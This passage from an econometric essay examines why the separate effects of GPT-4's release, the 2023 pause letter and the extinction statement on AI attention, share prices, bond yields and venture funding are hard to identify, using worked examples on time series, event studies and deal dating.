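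People can also act before an event. Hausman and Rapson (2017), in *Regression Discontinuity in Time*, give the example of power plants that install pollution controls before a new rule requires them. Air quality then improves before the rule takes effect, and researchers have no direct way to test whether plants acted early. The pause letter's organisers had approached hundreds of people weeks before publication, so some of the letter's influence may have preceded it. As a precaution, researchers commonly discard the days just before and after an event. In March 2023, that would remove the days between GPT-4's release and the letter, which researchers need to tell the two effects apart.

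### Two events eight days apart

Suppose someone records a daily index of AI activity for 180 days from 1 January 2023. GPT-4 comes out on day 73, and the pause letter is dated day 81. Suppose also that GPT-4 immediately and permanently raises the index by 10 points, and that neither the letter nor any later event affects it.

A researcher who models only the letter, as a single jump with no trend, compares the average from day 81 onwards with the average before it. The later average is 10 points above the starting level, and the earlier one is 1 point above it because 8 of the first 80 days came after GPT-4. The researcher therefore estimates that the letter added 9 points, when it added none. *The Revolution Will Be Hard to Evaluate* (Matthay, Hagan and colleagues, 2021) describes the same mistake in research on social policy. If governments usually adopt a useless policy together with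 an effective one, a study that models only the useless policy will tend to find that it works.

Dating the letter to 29 March (day 88) instead of 22 March (day 81) still produces a false effect of 8.3 points. Adding a straight-line trend to the model reduces the two errors to 6.9 and 4.3 points, but it does so by fitting part of GPT-4's sudden jump as a gradual rise that never happened.

Including a step for GPT-4 as well removes the bias. The letter's estimated effect is then the average from day 81 onwards minus the average over days 73 to 80, and both averages include GPT-4's 10 points. But the baseline for judging the letter shrinks from 80 days to 8.

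Including both steps in the model makes the estimate of the letter's effect less precise. Let σ² be the variance of the daily noise, and assume for now that the noise is independent from day to day. With only the letter in the model, the variance of its estimated effect is σ²(1/100 + 1/80), or 0.0225σ². With both steps, it is σ²(1/100 + 1/8), or 0.135σ², which is 6 times as large. Statisticians call this ratio the *variance inflation factor*. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it is about 2.4 times as large.

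If the daily noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the letter's estimated effect rises from 1.5 to 3.7 points. A 95% confidence interval would then extend about 7 points either side of the estimate. Even if the letter had half the effect of GPT-4, the researcher might well be unable to distinguish that effect from zero. Serial correlation makes this worse. With a day-to-day correlation of 0.6, the 8 days between the two events give about as much information about their average as two or three independent days would.

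The table gives the results for both dates. Its last row but two allows GPT-4's effect to build up slowly, a case discussed below.

| Model | Letter dated 22 March | Letter dated 29 March |
|---|---|---|
| False effect, letter only | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| False effect, letter and a trend | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| False effect, both steps | 0 | 0 |
| False effect, both steps, if GPT-4's effect builds over 30 days | 7.7 | 7.0 |
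| Standard error, letter only | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Standard error, both steps | 3.7 | 2.8 |

A sixfold increase in variance isn't unusual. Matthay and colleagues examined 13 databases of social policies and found that adopting policies together increased the variance of estimated effects by a median factor of 57. But their databases covered many states, countries or cities over many years, so some places adopted one policy without the other, whereas March 2023 is a single case.

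The same problem applies to the extinction statement. Nvidia announced its sales forecast on 24 May, six days before the statement. A model with a separate step for each event would have only those six days as the baseline for the statement.

### Monthly data and the meaning of identification

GPT-4 and the letter both came out in March, so their steps are identical in monthly data. The regression can estimate their combined effect but cannot divide it between them. If the index rises by 10 points, GPT-4 may have added all 10, the letter may have added all 10, or GPT-4 may have added 15 while the letter subtracted 5. These possibilities all fit the data equally well, and statistical software will either report an error or drop one of the steps.

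Monthly figures are common in this field. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026), for instance, measures American interest in AI using monthly Google searches for 20 terms. Such data can work well for following AI's rise over several years, but they are too coarse to separate two events in the same month.

Economists call this a failure of *identification*. In his lecture slides, *Identification*, Schrimpf (2025) asks whether we could learn the true value of a quantity if we knew the true distribution of the data, which sets aside the usual worry about small samples. Bojinov (2020) gives a more formal definition in *A general theory of identification*. Roughly, a parameter is identifiable if different values of it always imply different distributions of data. In the monthly example, very different values of the letter's effect imply exactly the same data, so the effect isn't identified. More monthly data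 would only improve the estimate of the total.

Askitas, Tatsiramos and Verheyden (2021) faced both versions of this problem when they studied lockdown policies in *Estimating worldwide effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 incidence*. If two policies overlap completely during the study period, their separate effects cannot be identified. If they overlap partly, the effects can be identified, but the estimates have high variance. The overlap is complete in the monthly index and partial in the daily index.

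Extra assumptions can narrow the possibilities. If the two events had a combined effect of 10 points and neither could have lowered the index, the letter's effect must lie between 0 and 10 points. But some people think the warnings deterred investors, so an analyst can't assume that the letter didn't lower the index. If either event could have lowered it, the total puts no limit on the letter's effect in either direction.

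Another option is to study the combined effect, which Matthay and colleagues suggest may be more useful when policies always arrive together. That makes sense for a government deciding whether to adopt the whole package, but it doesn't help with the argument about 2023, which is about how much of the boom came from warnings and how much from new models.

### If GPT-4's effect took weeks to build

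The two-step model worked on the daily index because GPT-4's whole effect arrived on day 73. In reality, people needed time to try GPT-4, tell their colleagues and build products with it. Suppose instead that the same 10 points build up evenly over 30 days. By day 80, the index has risen by less than 3 points, and its average over days 73 to 80 is only 1.5 points above the starting level. From day 81 onwards, the average is 9.2 points above it. The two-step model therefore assigns 7.7 points to the letter and 1.5 to GPT-4, even though it includes both events on their correct dates and the letter still has no effect.

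A slow build-up can have a simple explanation. Hausman and Rapson discuss pollution that lingers, so that each day's level includes some from the day before. Interest in AI may linger in the same way, since people who use it one day write and talk about it the next. If GPT-4 adds 1 point of new interest every day and 90% of existing interest carries over to the next day, the effect grows towards 10 points but has reached only 5.7 by day 80. The two-step model would then assign 6 points to the letter.

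The researcher could allow GPT-4 to change the slope of the index as well as its level, but would have to estimate the new slope from the 8 days before the letter. In the 30-day example, the index rises by a third of a point a day during those 8 days. A straight line at that rate would reach 36 points by day 180, but the actual index stops rising at 10. The researcher would conclude that the letter had lowered the index by 26 points by the end of June.

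Letting GPT-4's effect vary freely over time would not separate it from the letter's. *Choosing an analytic approach*, a guide to evaluating state policies, recommends estimating time-varying effects if they are likely to change after a policy begins, which is sound advice when only one policy is changing. Here, if GPT-4's effect can follow any path, that path can include a rise on day 81 or day 88, and nothing in the index would distinguish the rise from an effect of the letter. This is the most important part of the case against the 2023 data because it would hold even if the index had no noise, so better measurement can't fix it.

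The same difficulty can make releases look too important. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied 137,154 posts from the ChatGPT forum on Reddit. They let the trend in each topic change direction only at twelve major model releases, so if a warning soon after a release had changed a trend, they could have attributed the change to the release. They also averaged each series over 30 days, which is reasonable for following a topic over three years but would blend the effects of GPT-4 and the letter. They don't claim to have measured causes, and they note that a full interrupted time series would allow causal claims only under assumptions that can be strong.

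### Why a longer record doesn't help

More data would hardly make the estimate of the letter's effect more certain. The term 1/8 in the variance comes from the 8 days between GPT-4's release and the letter, and later measurements cannot add to those days. Extending the daily index to the end of 2023 would reduce the letter's standard error from 3.67 to 3.58, and extending it indefinitely would reduce it only to 3.54. Data from before GPT-4's release would make no difference in the simple two-step model.

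Hausman and Rapson explain the general problem by comparing two methods. In an ordinary *regression discontinuity*, researchers compare cases just either side of a cutoff. If a rule applies only to power plants above 1,000 megawatts, they can compare plants of 990 and 1,010 megawatts, which should be alike in most other ways. They can make the estimate more precise by finding more plants close to the cutoff. In *regression discontinuity in time*, the cutoff is a date, and researchers can't find more days close to 29 March 2023, so they add weeks or years further away. Most of the 14 papers Hausman and Rapson examined used at least two years of data, and several used eight or more.

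Data far from the event can also distort the estimate. In one simulation, Hausman and Rapson added an artificial effect of −0.20 to real air-pollution records, removed it after a year, and analysed the records as if the effect were permanent. Fitting a flexible curve to eight years of data gave an average estimate of −0.27, larger than the effect had ever been. Using only 30 days on each side gave an average of −0.19, but the individual estimates varied more than twice as much. For 2023, a long window would include later models, the extinction statement and higher interest rates, while a short one would leave very little data.

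*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) estimates how Meta's release of its LLaMA model in early 2023 affected researchers' public contributions on the code-sharing site GitHub. To keep GPT-4 out of the results, one check uses data only up to the day before GPT-4's release. The estimates remain significant but become smaller, probably because LLaMA had been out for only a few weeks and hadn't had its full effect. An analyst could keep the letter out of a study of GPT-4 in the same way, by ending the data just before the letter appeared. But ending the data early can't keep GPT-4 out of a study of the letter, because GPT-4 was already having an effect when the letter appeared.

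Regression discontinuity suggests a good reply to the third view. Even if GPT-4's effect took weeks to build, it probably grew fairly smoothly, so a sharp jump on 29 March, the day the letter reached the press, would be evidence that something happened that day. Diebold (2017), in *Regression Discontinuity and Event Studies in Time Series*, considers this method essentially an event study. He thinks linking a change to an event is comparatively easy within a narrow window and "very challenging, but not hopeless" within a wide one.

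This reply works best for things people do within hours, such as searching the web, though other AI news from the same day could have caused the jump. It's much less useful for funding and hiring, which respond more slowly, and companies choose when to announce a funding round. The claim that warnings fed the boom is also about the following months, so a jump lasting a day or two would be little evidence for or against it. The third view is therefore more convincing about funding and hiring than about attention.

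### What a control series can add

A *control series* can remove some of the other influences. *The use of controls in interrupted time series studies* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2018) gives the main requirement, which is that the same outside events affect both the control and the series being studied, while the event under study affects only the latter. The two series can be at different levels because each is compared with its own earlier trend.

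Suppose AI companies and other start-ups each raise 100 units a month. A bank failure then cuts each group's monthly funding by 20 units, and a warning raises AI funding by 10. AI funding falls to 90 and other funding to 80. Someone looking only at AI would think the warning had driven money away. Comparing the two groups shows the warning's true effect, a gain of 10 units.

Now suppose a new model also brings AI companies 15 units of funding. They raise 105, other start-ups still raise 80, and the gap is 25. The control removes the effect of the bank failure but not the effect of the model, because the model didn't affect the control. For the pause letter, a good control would be something that GPT-4 affected as much as it affected AI funding and that the letter didn't affect. Such a series is very hard to find. Funding for companies outside AI can help control for interest rates and bank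 failures, but it can't separate the effect of GPT-4 from the effect of the letter.

A control can closely resemble the group being studied and still not account for another event that affected the outcome. Lopez Bernal and colleagues illustrate this with the dimming of street lights in Birmingham and the Black Country, in the English Midlands. Road casualties at night fell after the lights were dimmed. Daytime casualties fell too, when the lights were off anyway, so something else had probably caused the drop. But when they used night-time casualties in a similar region as the control, the dimming seemed to have caused the drop. The other region matched well on population, age and unemployment, but it couldn't account for changes in road layout or record-keeping specific to the Midlands.

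Controls also fail if the event affects them indirectly, for example through substitution. If the 10 units that the warning brought to AI would otherwise have gone to other start-ups, then AI raises 90 and the others raise 70. The gap is 20, twice the amount that AI gained. This is a serious possibility in venture capital, because a fund that puts more money into AI has less for everything else.

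The other way is contamination, where the event also affects the control. Suppose the warning brings AI 10 units but also makes investors more interested in other new technology, which gains 4 units. AI raises 90, the others raise 84, and the gap is only 6. If the warning instead made investors fear regulation of technology in general, other start-ups might lose 4 units, and the gap would be 14. The researcher sees only the gap and can't tell from the same records whether it is too small or too large. A control closer to AI, such as computer chip makers, should share more of GPT-4's influence, but the letter is also more likely to contaminate it.

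Comparisons between countries could also provide controls. Askitas and colleagues could estimate the effects of separate lockdown policies because 175 countries introduced them at different times and with different strictness. But GPT-4 and the pause letter each reached most of the world's press and investors at about the same time. Italy is a partial exception, because its regulator's block kept ChatGPT out for most of April while Italians could still read about the letter. Comparing Italy with its neighbours might show how much access to ChatGPT affected Italian searches. It would show much less about funding, since the leading laboratories raised most of their money elsewhere. The block was also prominent news about the dangers of AI, which complicates the comparison.

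## What event studies and placebo dates can test

Share and bond prices respond to news within hours or days, much faster than funding and hiring do. An investor who read the pause letter on 29 March 2023 and decided that AI was undervalued could buy Nvidia shares that afternoon. If enough investors did the same, the price would rise straight away. An *event study* measures such movements in a short window around a dated event, so that other news has less time to affect prices.

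The method requires daily share prices, however, and OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies without them. Researchers have to use listed companies instead, such as those that supply the laboratories with chips or use their models. The results therefore show whether investors changed their minds about those companies, not whether a laboratory raised more money or hired more people.

### Abnormal returns and event windows

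A share's return is the percentage change in its price. Some of that change usually comes from the whole market rising or falling, so researchers subtract it. What is left is the *abnormal return*:

AR = R − β × M

R is the share's return on a given day, M is the market's return, and β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market. Researchers estimate β from data before the event. If β is 1.5 and the market rises 1%, the share should rise 1.5%. If the share actually rises 4%, its abnormal return is the difference, 2.5%.

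The *event window* is the set of days on which the researcher expects a reaction. Adding up the abnormal returns over those days gives the *cumulative abnormal return*:

CAR = AR₁ + AR₂ + … + ARₙ

If a share's abnormal returns over three days are 2.5%, −0.5% and 1%, its three-day cumulative abnormal return (CAR) is 3%. The counterfactual is that, without the event, the share would have kept its usual relationship with the market.

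A short window can miss a slow reaction. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell 17% between 24 and 27 January, after data on R1's adoption had appeared. A window covering the first three trading days after the release would have missed this. The paper also reports substantial confounding news even in the window that included the fall.

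### Share prices after ChatGPT's launch

ChatGPT's launch is a good subject for an event study because it surprised most investors and came months before either warning. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) compared companies whose employees did work that ChatGPT could speed up with companies whose employees mostly did other work. Over the two weeks after the launch, shares in the first group gained about 5% relative to shares in the second.

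A fuller version of the study, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), *The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values*, explains how they scored the companies. They started with a US government database that lists 19,265 tasks across 923 occupations, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo score each task. A task scored 1 if ChatGPT could at least halve the time it took without lowering the quality, 0.5 if that would require additional software, and 0 otherwise. For example, adjusting a telemarketer's sales script scored 1, and connecting heating equipment scored 0. About 14% of tasks scored 1 and another 22% scored 0.5.

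An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, and a company's score is the average of its employees' occupation scores. A company with half its staff in jobs that score 60% and half in jobs that score 10% would score 35%, the average for the 2,518 companies in the study. IBM scored high, while Starbucks and Walmart scored low.

The researchers then sorted the companies into five groups by score. They measured the return on a portfolio that buys the most exposed group and bets against the least exposed. From 30 November to 14 December 2022, this portfolio earned an abnormal return of 0.44% a day, or 4.8% over the 11 trading days. The daily figure was still 0.38% when they left out technology companies and adjusted for several other known influences on share prices.

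There was no significant gap in the periods just before and after the window. This is reassuring, but a few neighbouring periods can't show how often a gap as large as the one in the window appears by chance.

The 4.8% gain is good evidence that a product launch alone can change what investors think companies are worth. It is weaker evidence about funding for advanced AI development, because most of the exposed companies were potential users of AI. But Eisfeldt and colleagues also tried four measures of whether a company sold AI or built it into its products, and three of them predicted higher returns in the same two weeks. Those companies are closer to the ones the warnings supposedly helped.

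The launch also seems to have alerted investors to risks. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) studies the same two weeks using ESG scores, which rate companies on environmental, social and governance issues. It finds that companies with low scores did 4 percentage points worse than companies with high ones, after allowing for how much AI might raise productivity. The gap came mainly from social issues, especially data privacy and security. If this is right, a release can work partly as a warning even without a public letter.

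GPT-4 is much harder to study this way. Eisfeldt and colleagues decided they couldn't repeat their analysis for it because investors already knew the model was coming and were unsure only of its abilities and exact release date. Their portfolio had another run of high returns in early March 2023, before GPT-4 came out. An analyst who can't measure the market's reaction to GPT-4 can't separate it from any reaction to the pause letter, which the press reported two weeks later.

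### Bond yields and random dates

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines many releases instead of one, and government bonds instead of shares. A bond's *yield* is the annual return from buying it at today's price and holding it until it is repaid. Yields on 30-year bonds partly reflect what investors expect of the economy decades from now, so news that AI will transform the economy should change those yields.

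They collected 18 major model releases from 2023 and 2024 by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. GPT-4 and Claude came out on the same day, which leaves 17 dates. For each date, they measured the change in yield from 15 trading days before the release to 15 trading days after it. They then took the median change so that one extreme event couldn't dominate the result. Two dates in December 2024 were too close to the end of the data, so the result for this window uses 15 dates.

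Long-term yields fell by more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) around the typical release. To test whether that was unusual, the researchers picked the same number of trading days at random, called *placebo dates*, and calculated the median change around them. They repeated this 5,000 times. This *permutation test* gives a p-value, the probability of a change at least as extreme as the real one if releases had no effect and their dates were effectively random.

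The p-value was 0.038 for 30-year Treasury bonds, below the usual threshold of 0.05, but 0.054 for 20-year bonds and 0.150 for 10-year bonds. When the test used only 5 days on each side of the release, the p-value for 30-year bonds was 0.064.

The researchers also tested the size of the changes, ignoring whether yields rose or fell, and found nothing significant at any maturity. For 30-year bonds over 15 days, the p-value was 0.764. The researchers had expected unusually large moves in no consistent direction. Instead, yields moved about as much around releases as at other times, but fell more often. That could happen if each release lowered yields slightly, but a series of large moves would be a clearer sign of important news.

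Silicon Valley Bank failed four days before the GPT-4 release, which could have lowered yields because investors often buy safe bonds when banks fail. Andrews and Farboodi therefore repeated the analysis without each date in turn, then without every possible pair and trio of dates. Yields still fell in every case. The results stayed significant at many points in the window when any single date was removed, but were more fragile when two or three were.

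Laboratories might also happen to release models around scheduled economic news. To check this, the researchers drew placebo dates only from days with inflation figures, jobs reports, retail sales figures, Treasury auctions or big technology companies' earnings. The falls around releases still looked unusual. They also looked unlike the changes around Federal Reserve meetings and technology conferences, although there were too few of these events to draw placebo dates from at random. The results were similar after the researchers adjusted for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news, but less statistically significant when they adjusted for all three at once.

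In a July 2026 revision, Andrews and Farboodi extended the study to 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025. After they corrected for testing many bonds, the p-value was 0.039 using 15 days on each side of each date and 0.132 using 30 days. The falls came mainly around releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. This makes coincidence less likely, because an unrelated cause would have had to coincide with the changes in forecasts as well as the dates.

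The choice of releases may matter, though. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren found that yields *rose* by roughly 10 basis points around the typical release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. With those releases included, the cumulative effect was hard to distinguish from zero. Yet when Andrews and Farboodi added Meta and DeepSeek, which both released open-weight models, their results stayed similar. Their finding is therefore reasonable evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI releases, but it is not strong enough to measure the effect of those releases.

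### The same test applied to the warnings

Searches of the web and preprint archives found no event study of either the pause letter or the extinction statement. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, studied a related question using 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about AI risk from 2016 to 2025. Shen sorted the articles by type of risk but got no usable daily measure for failures of AI systems themselves, the category closest to the two warnings. Only exposure to news about misinformation reliably predicted stock returns, and the misinformation measure peaked mostly when governments or companies announced AI rules and commitments.

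*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), the event study closest in time to the pause letter, examines Italy's block on ChatGPT. The Italian authority acted on 31 March, two days after the press reported the letter. Over the four weeks of the block, Italian companies more exposed to generative AI lost about 9% relative to less exposed ones, when compared with similar companies elsewhere in Europe.

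That comparison can't measure the letter's own effect, because the letter reached investors all over Europe and its influence largely cancels out. The result does show that limits on AI can hurt share prices, which fits the view that the warnings deterred investors. But the block took away a product that companies were already using, while the letter only asked laboratories to stop training larger models.

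Applying Andrews and Farboodi's procedure to the pause letter would mean using a window of 15 trading days on each side of 29 March, from 8 March to 20 April. That window includes the release of GPT-4, the bank failure and the rate rise. Andrews and Farboodi could drop their March date and still have 14 others, but a researcher studying the two warnings would have only the extinction statement left.

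The overlap affects their study too. The press reported the letter 11 trading days after GPT-4's release, so their measurement for GPT-4 includes any effect the letter had on yields. This hardly affects a median across 15 dates, but the March figure alone doesn't isolate the effect of the release.

A narrower window would help, but placebo dates can show only that a movement was unusual. If AI shares had risen more on 30 March than on almost any other day of the year, a permutation test would give the same low p-value whether investors were reacting to the letter, to the other AI news of 29 March or, belatedly, to GPT-4.

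The test also assumes that the event could equally have happened on another day. This is doubtful for model releases and plainly wrong for the pause letter, which was partly a response to GPT-4. A fairer test would compare the letter's date with other days that came 11 trading days after a major release but had no letter. If AI shares usually rise at that point, a rise after the letter would not be unusual.

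There are too few such days for a two-sided test to reach the usual 0.05 threshold, however strongly the market reacted. The 2025 study has 17 release dates, so leaving out GPT-4's gives 16 placebo dates. Even if the letter's date had a larger rise than all 16, the p-value would be 1/17, or about 0.06. Allowing for a fall as well as a rise doubles it to 0.12. With the 30 dates in the revised study, the lowest two-sided p-value is still 0.07.

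### How large a reaction would have to be

Even with perfectly timed and isolated warnings, ordinary price movements could hide a substantial effect. Suppose a chip maker's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 3% a day. If the days are independent, the standard deviation over three days is 3% × √3, or 5.2%. A movement normally counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero, so the three-day cumulative abnormal return (CAR) would have to exceed 10.2% in either direction.

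*Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect that exists. If a warning truly raised the share price by 5%, this test would detect the effect only about 16% of the time. A 5% rise would add $30 billion to the value of a $600 billion company, three times Microsoft's reported investment in OpenAI. The true effect would need to be about 14.5% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

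The table shows how large a movement has to be to stand out. The last column assumes a portfolio like the one in the ChatGPT study, with a standard deviation of 0.5% a day. That portfolio holds many companies and bets against many others, so much of the daily noise cancels out.

| Length of window | One share, one warning | One share, average of both warnings | Portfolio, one warning |
|---|---|---|---|
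| 1 trading day | 5.9% | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| 3 trading days | 10.2% | 7.2% | 1.7% |
| 8 trading days | 16.6% | 11.8% | 2.8% |
| 11 trading days | 19.5% | 13.8% | 3.2% |
| 30 trading days | 32.2% | 22.8% | 5.4% |

The eight-day window in the table would run from 22 to 31 March, which includes both possible dates for the pause letter. A window that wide would catch early readers of the letter, but it could not detect a 15% rise in a single share. Averaging over more warnings would reduce the smallest detectable rise, but only slowly. It would take about 26 separate warnings to bring the three-day figure down to 2%.

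Real releases show the same problem. Nvidia fell 4.6% after the release of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. With the volatility assumed here, a fall that size wouldn't stand out even in a one-day window. In their revised study, Andrews and Farboodi found that Nvidia's shares mostly behaved around releases as they did around random dates. If the method can barely detect model releases in Nvidia's share price, finding no reaction to a warning would be very weak evidence that the warning had no effect.

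A portfolio makes an effect easier to detect. The 4.8% gap after ChatGPT's launch is well above the 3.2% in the table for 11 days, but it would be too small to detect in a single share. For the pause letter, a researcher could buy companies that supply the training of large models, such as AI chip makers, and bet against companies that only use existing models. If the letter made investors keener on building AI, the portfolio should gain, and if they feared a moratorium on training, it should lose. This would remove much of the noise but not the effect of GPT-4, which could affect suppliers and users differently for weeks.

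### Nvidia's results and the extinction statement

An event study of the extinction statement could pick up the effect of Nvidia's results, even though none of the releases in Andrews and Farboodi's list came within 15 trading days of the statement. Nvidia published its results and sales forecast after the market closed on 24 May, and its shares rose by about 24% the next day. Only one trading day separated that jump from the statement on 30 May, because a weekend and a public holiday fell between them.

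A researcher who chooses the window carelessly could credit the statement with a jump that came before it. The window might start two trading days before the statement, in case the news had leaked, and end two days after it. With a daily standard deviation of 3%, a five-day CAR needs to exceed 13.1% to be significant. Nvidia's jump alone would put the CAR far above that, even if the share price moved normally on 30 May and afterwards.

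Starting the window on 30 May avoids this mistake, but the jump can still distort the results. Suppose the researcher estimates normal volatility from the previous 60 trading days, and the standard deviation of daily returns is 3% without the 24% day. Including that day raises the estimate to 4.3% and the three-day threshold from 10.2% to 14.6%, which would make a real reaction to the statement even harder to detect.

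The jump distorts a placebo-date test less because the test ranks windows. A year has about 250 three-day windows, and only three of them include 25 May. To reach the 5% threshold, the statement's window would have to be among the 12 or so most extreme, and the windows that include Nvidia's jump could fill at most three of those places. But no placebo test can rule out that investors were still buying because of Nvidia's forecast when the statement appeared. The largest reaction can come several days after the news, as it did with DeepSeek's R1.

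Studying bonds would partly avoid the effect of Nvidia's results, but Congress was voting on the federal debt limit that same week, and that alone could have moved Treasury yields.

### Fear of extinction and hope of abundance

Even if yields jumped on 30 May and nothing else happened that day, it would be unclear what investors had learned from the statement. In the economic model that Andrews and Farboodi use, "doom" (human extinction) and "bliss" (growth so fast that material scarcity ends) affect bond prices in exactly the same way. A bond is worthless to its owner after either one, because the owner is either dead or already has everything they want. The more likely investors think either outcome is, the less they will pay for a bond that matures in 30 years, and the higher its yield.

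Leaving out uncertainty about growth, a simplified version of their equation is:

yield ≈ ρ + δ + γg

Here ρ is how impatient people are to spend, δ is the yearly probability of doom or bliss, g is expected growth in consumption, and γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If the extinction statement persuaded investors that the yearly probability of extinction was 0.3% instead of 0.1%, yields would rise by 0.2 percentage points. They would rise by the same amount if the probability of bliss went up by 0.2 points instead or, when γ is 2, if expected growth went up by 0.1 points.

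These possibilities have very different implications for the argument about 2023, but bond yields would have moved in the same direction whether investors took the statement as evidence of AI's power or simply became frightened. And if investors grew more afraid of extinction but also expected new regulation to slow growth, the two changes could cancel out and leave yields unchanged.

In this model, hope and fear should both raise yields, but Andrews and Farboodi found that they fell around releases. Taken literally, their 2025 estimate means that the average release cut the yearly probability of doom or bliss by about 0.2 percentage points, or lowered expected growth. They considered this surprisingly large, and the revised estimate is about half as big.

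Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, offer a more optimistic explanation. If AI speeds up growth, the US government will collect more tax and its debt will be safer, so investors will accept a lower yield. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would lower yields by about 70 basis points if markets fully priced it in. Andrews and Farboodi found some evidence against this, because the cost of insuring against a US default mostly didn't change around releases. But if the explanation is even partly right, good news about AI can push yields down as well as up.

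Share prices are no easier to interpret. If Nvidia's shares rose on 30 May, the signatories may have convinced investors that AI is powerful. Investors may also have been relieved that the heads of the leading laboratories had signed a statement that, unlike the pause letter, didn't ask anyone to stop.

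## What the funding records show

Funding records cover companies that event studies of share prices can't, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They also directly measure investment in AI, which is what most of the argument is about. Their weakness is that the date on a funding round can fall months after the investor decided to take part, and two databases may date the same round differently.

### How a deal gets its date

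A venture deal usually starts with private talks. If they go well, the investor offers a *term sheet*, a short document that sets out the price and main conditions. Lawyers then draft the contracts, and the deal closes when both sides sign and the investor transfers the money. The company may announce the round that day, months later or never. Database firms such as CB Insights and Crunchbase record the round when they learn of it from the company, the press or an official filing.

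Microsoft's investment in OpenAI took most of a year to arrange. In April 2022, while Microsoft was preparing to invest, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he didn't want his company to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, according to GeekWire's report of his testimony in a lawsuit brought by Musk. Negotiations began that summer, according to court files examined by GeekWire. The press reported "advanced talks" on 20 October, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022). Semafor's *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT* (2023) reported that documents for other investors gave the end of 2022 as the target for closing. The investment was announced on 23 January 2023.

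The two companies were negotiating months before the public could use ChatGPT, so its launch can't have started the talks. A researcher who had only the January date would probably miss this. The launch may still have helped close the deal or raised the price. A share sale in 2021 had implied that OpenAI was worth nearly $20 billion, and the January deal valued it at $29 billion.

Google's first investment in Anthropic is just as hard to date. CB Insights lists it as $400 million on 3 February 2023. Data Center Dynamics cites a Financial Times report that Google invested $300 million in late 2022. *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), a decision by Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, found that the companies signed the first version of a side agreement in October 2022. The deal therefore came either before ChatGPT's release or two months after it, depending on which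 step is used to date it.

Other rounds fall before or after the pause letter depending on which date is used. CB Insights lists a $300 million investment in Anthropic by the venture firm Spark Capital on 9 March. Anthropic announced a $450 million round led by Spark, and Gunderson Dettmer's *Spark Capital Leads Anthropic $450M Series C* (2023) dates that round to 23 May. These may be the same round, though the amounts differ. In July, the research group AI Impacts (2023) listed investments in two other developers, Adept and Character.AI, among those made since early April, but CB Insights dates both to the first half of March.

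Deals can also move fast, as when the French developer Mistral AI closed a round about four weeks after its founding. Suppose that deals are equally likely to take any length of time between one and seven months, and that the pause letter immediately raised the number of new deals entering discussion by 20%. The number of deals dated April to June would rise by only 2%, because most of them began before the letter. The rise would be 12% in the third quarter and 19% in the fourth. If GPT-4 had the same effect from 14 March, the figures would be 3%, 13% and 20%. The two effects would be almost indistinguishable by the time either was large enough to notice.

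Investors can also change their minds during talks, so a warning might affect deals already under way. The letter's effect would then appear earlier, but so would GPT-4's.

Databases are also incomplete at first. The investor Tunguz compared two copies of Crunchbase's data for the same period and found 427 seed rounds (a start-up's earliest funding) in the April 2020 copy and 719 in the October copy. *Lagged Deals and the Dynamic Nature of Venture Capital Databases*, by Hathaway, reports smaller revisions. In the year after they were first published, counts rose by 15–18% for the earliest rounds, about 14% for the next stage and 11% for later ones.

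The records have gaps partly because many start-ups first raise money through contracts that convert into shares later. According to *Hidden First Rounds* (Hathaway, 2019), these rounds don't appear until the company sells shares at a set price. American companies must file a form within 15 days of first selling securities privately, but Lehigh Business' *The Case of the Missing Form D* describes research suggesting that some firms deliberately don't file and face little penalty. The most recent quarter therefore tends to look weaker than it was. A deal count from July 2023 could have missed a small rise in deals after the pause letter, whatever its cause.

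### One deal changes the direction

CB Insights' *State of AI* (2023) puts global AI funding at $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2023, down 43% from $9.5 billion in the previous quarter and the lowest since early 2018. Its list of the ten largest deals omits OpenAI, although Microsoft's reported $10 billion investment in the company was 25 times the size of the largest deal listed. Adding that investment brings the total to $15.4 billion, up 62% from the previous quarter.

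CB Insights doesn't explain the omission, but its counting rules suggest some reasons. It counts only verified money that has already changed hands, and it excludes payments that depend on future milestones. Microsoft's announcement gave no amount, and Fortune (2023) reported that the $10 billion figure came from an unnamed source. Part of such a deal may also not be cash. *Shifting dynamics in generative AI funding* (Zwakman, Johnston and colleagues, 2024) notes that large technology companies often pay model developers in computing resources. Crunchbase did count the full $10 billion, and AI Impacts' chart of Crunchbase data has a large spike in January.

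Microsoft's investment came before both warnings, but it changes the baseline for judging what came afterwards. CB Insights counted $42.5 billion in AI startup funding for 2023, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Startups Acquired $42.5B Across 2,500 Equity Rounds in Past Year*. That summary lists OpenAI among the companies with massive rounds, so the total probably includes Microsoft's money. If it does, the last three quarters of 2023 averaged about $9.0 billion, slightly less than the fourth quarter of 2022. If it doesn't, they averaged $12.4 billion, well above that quarter.

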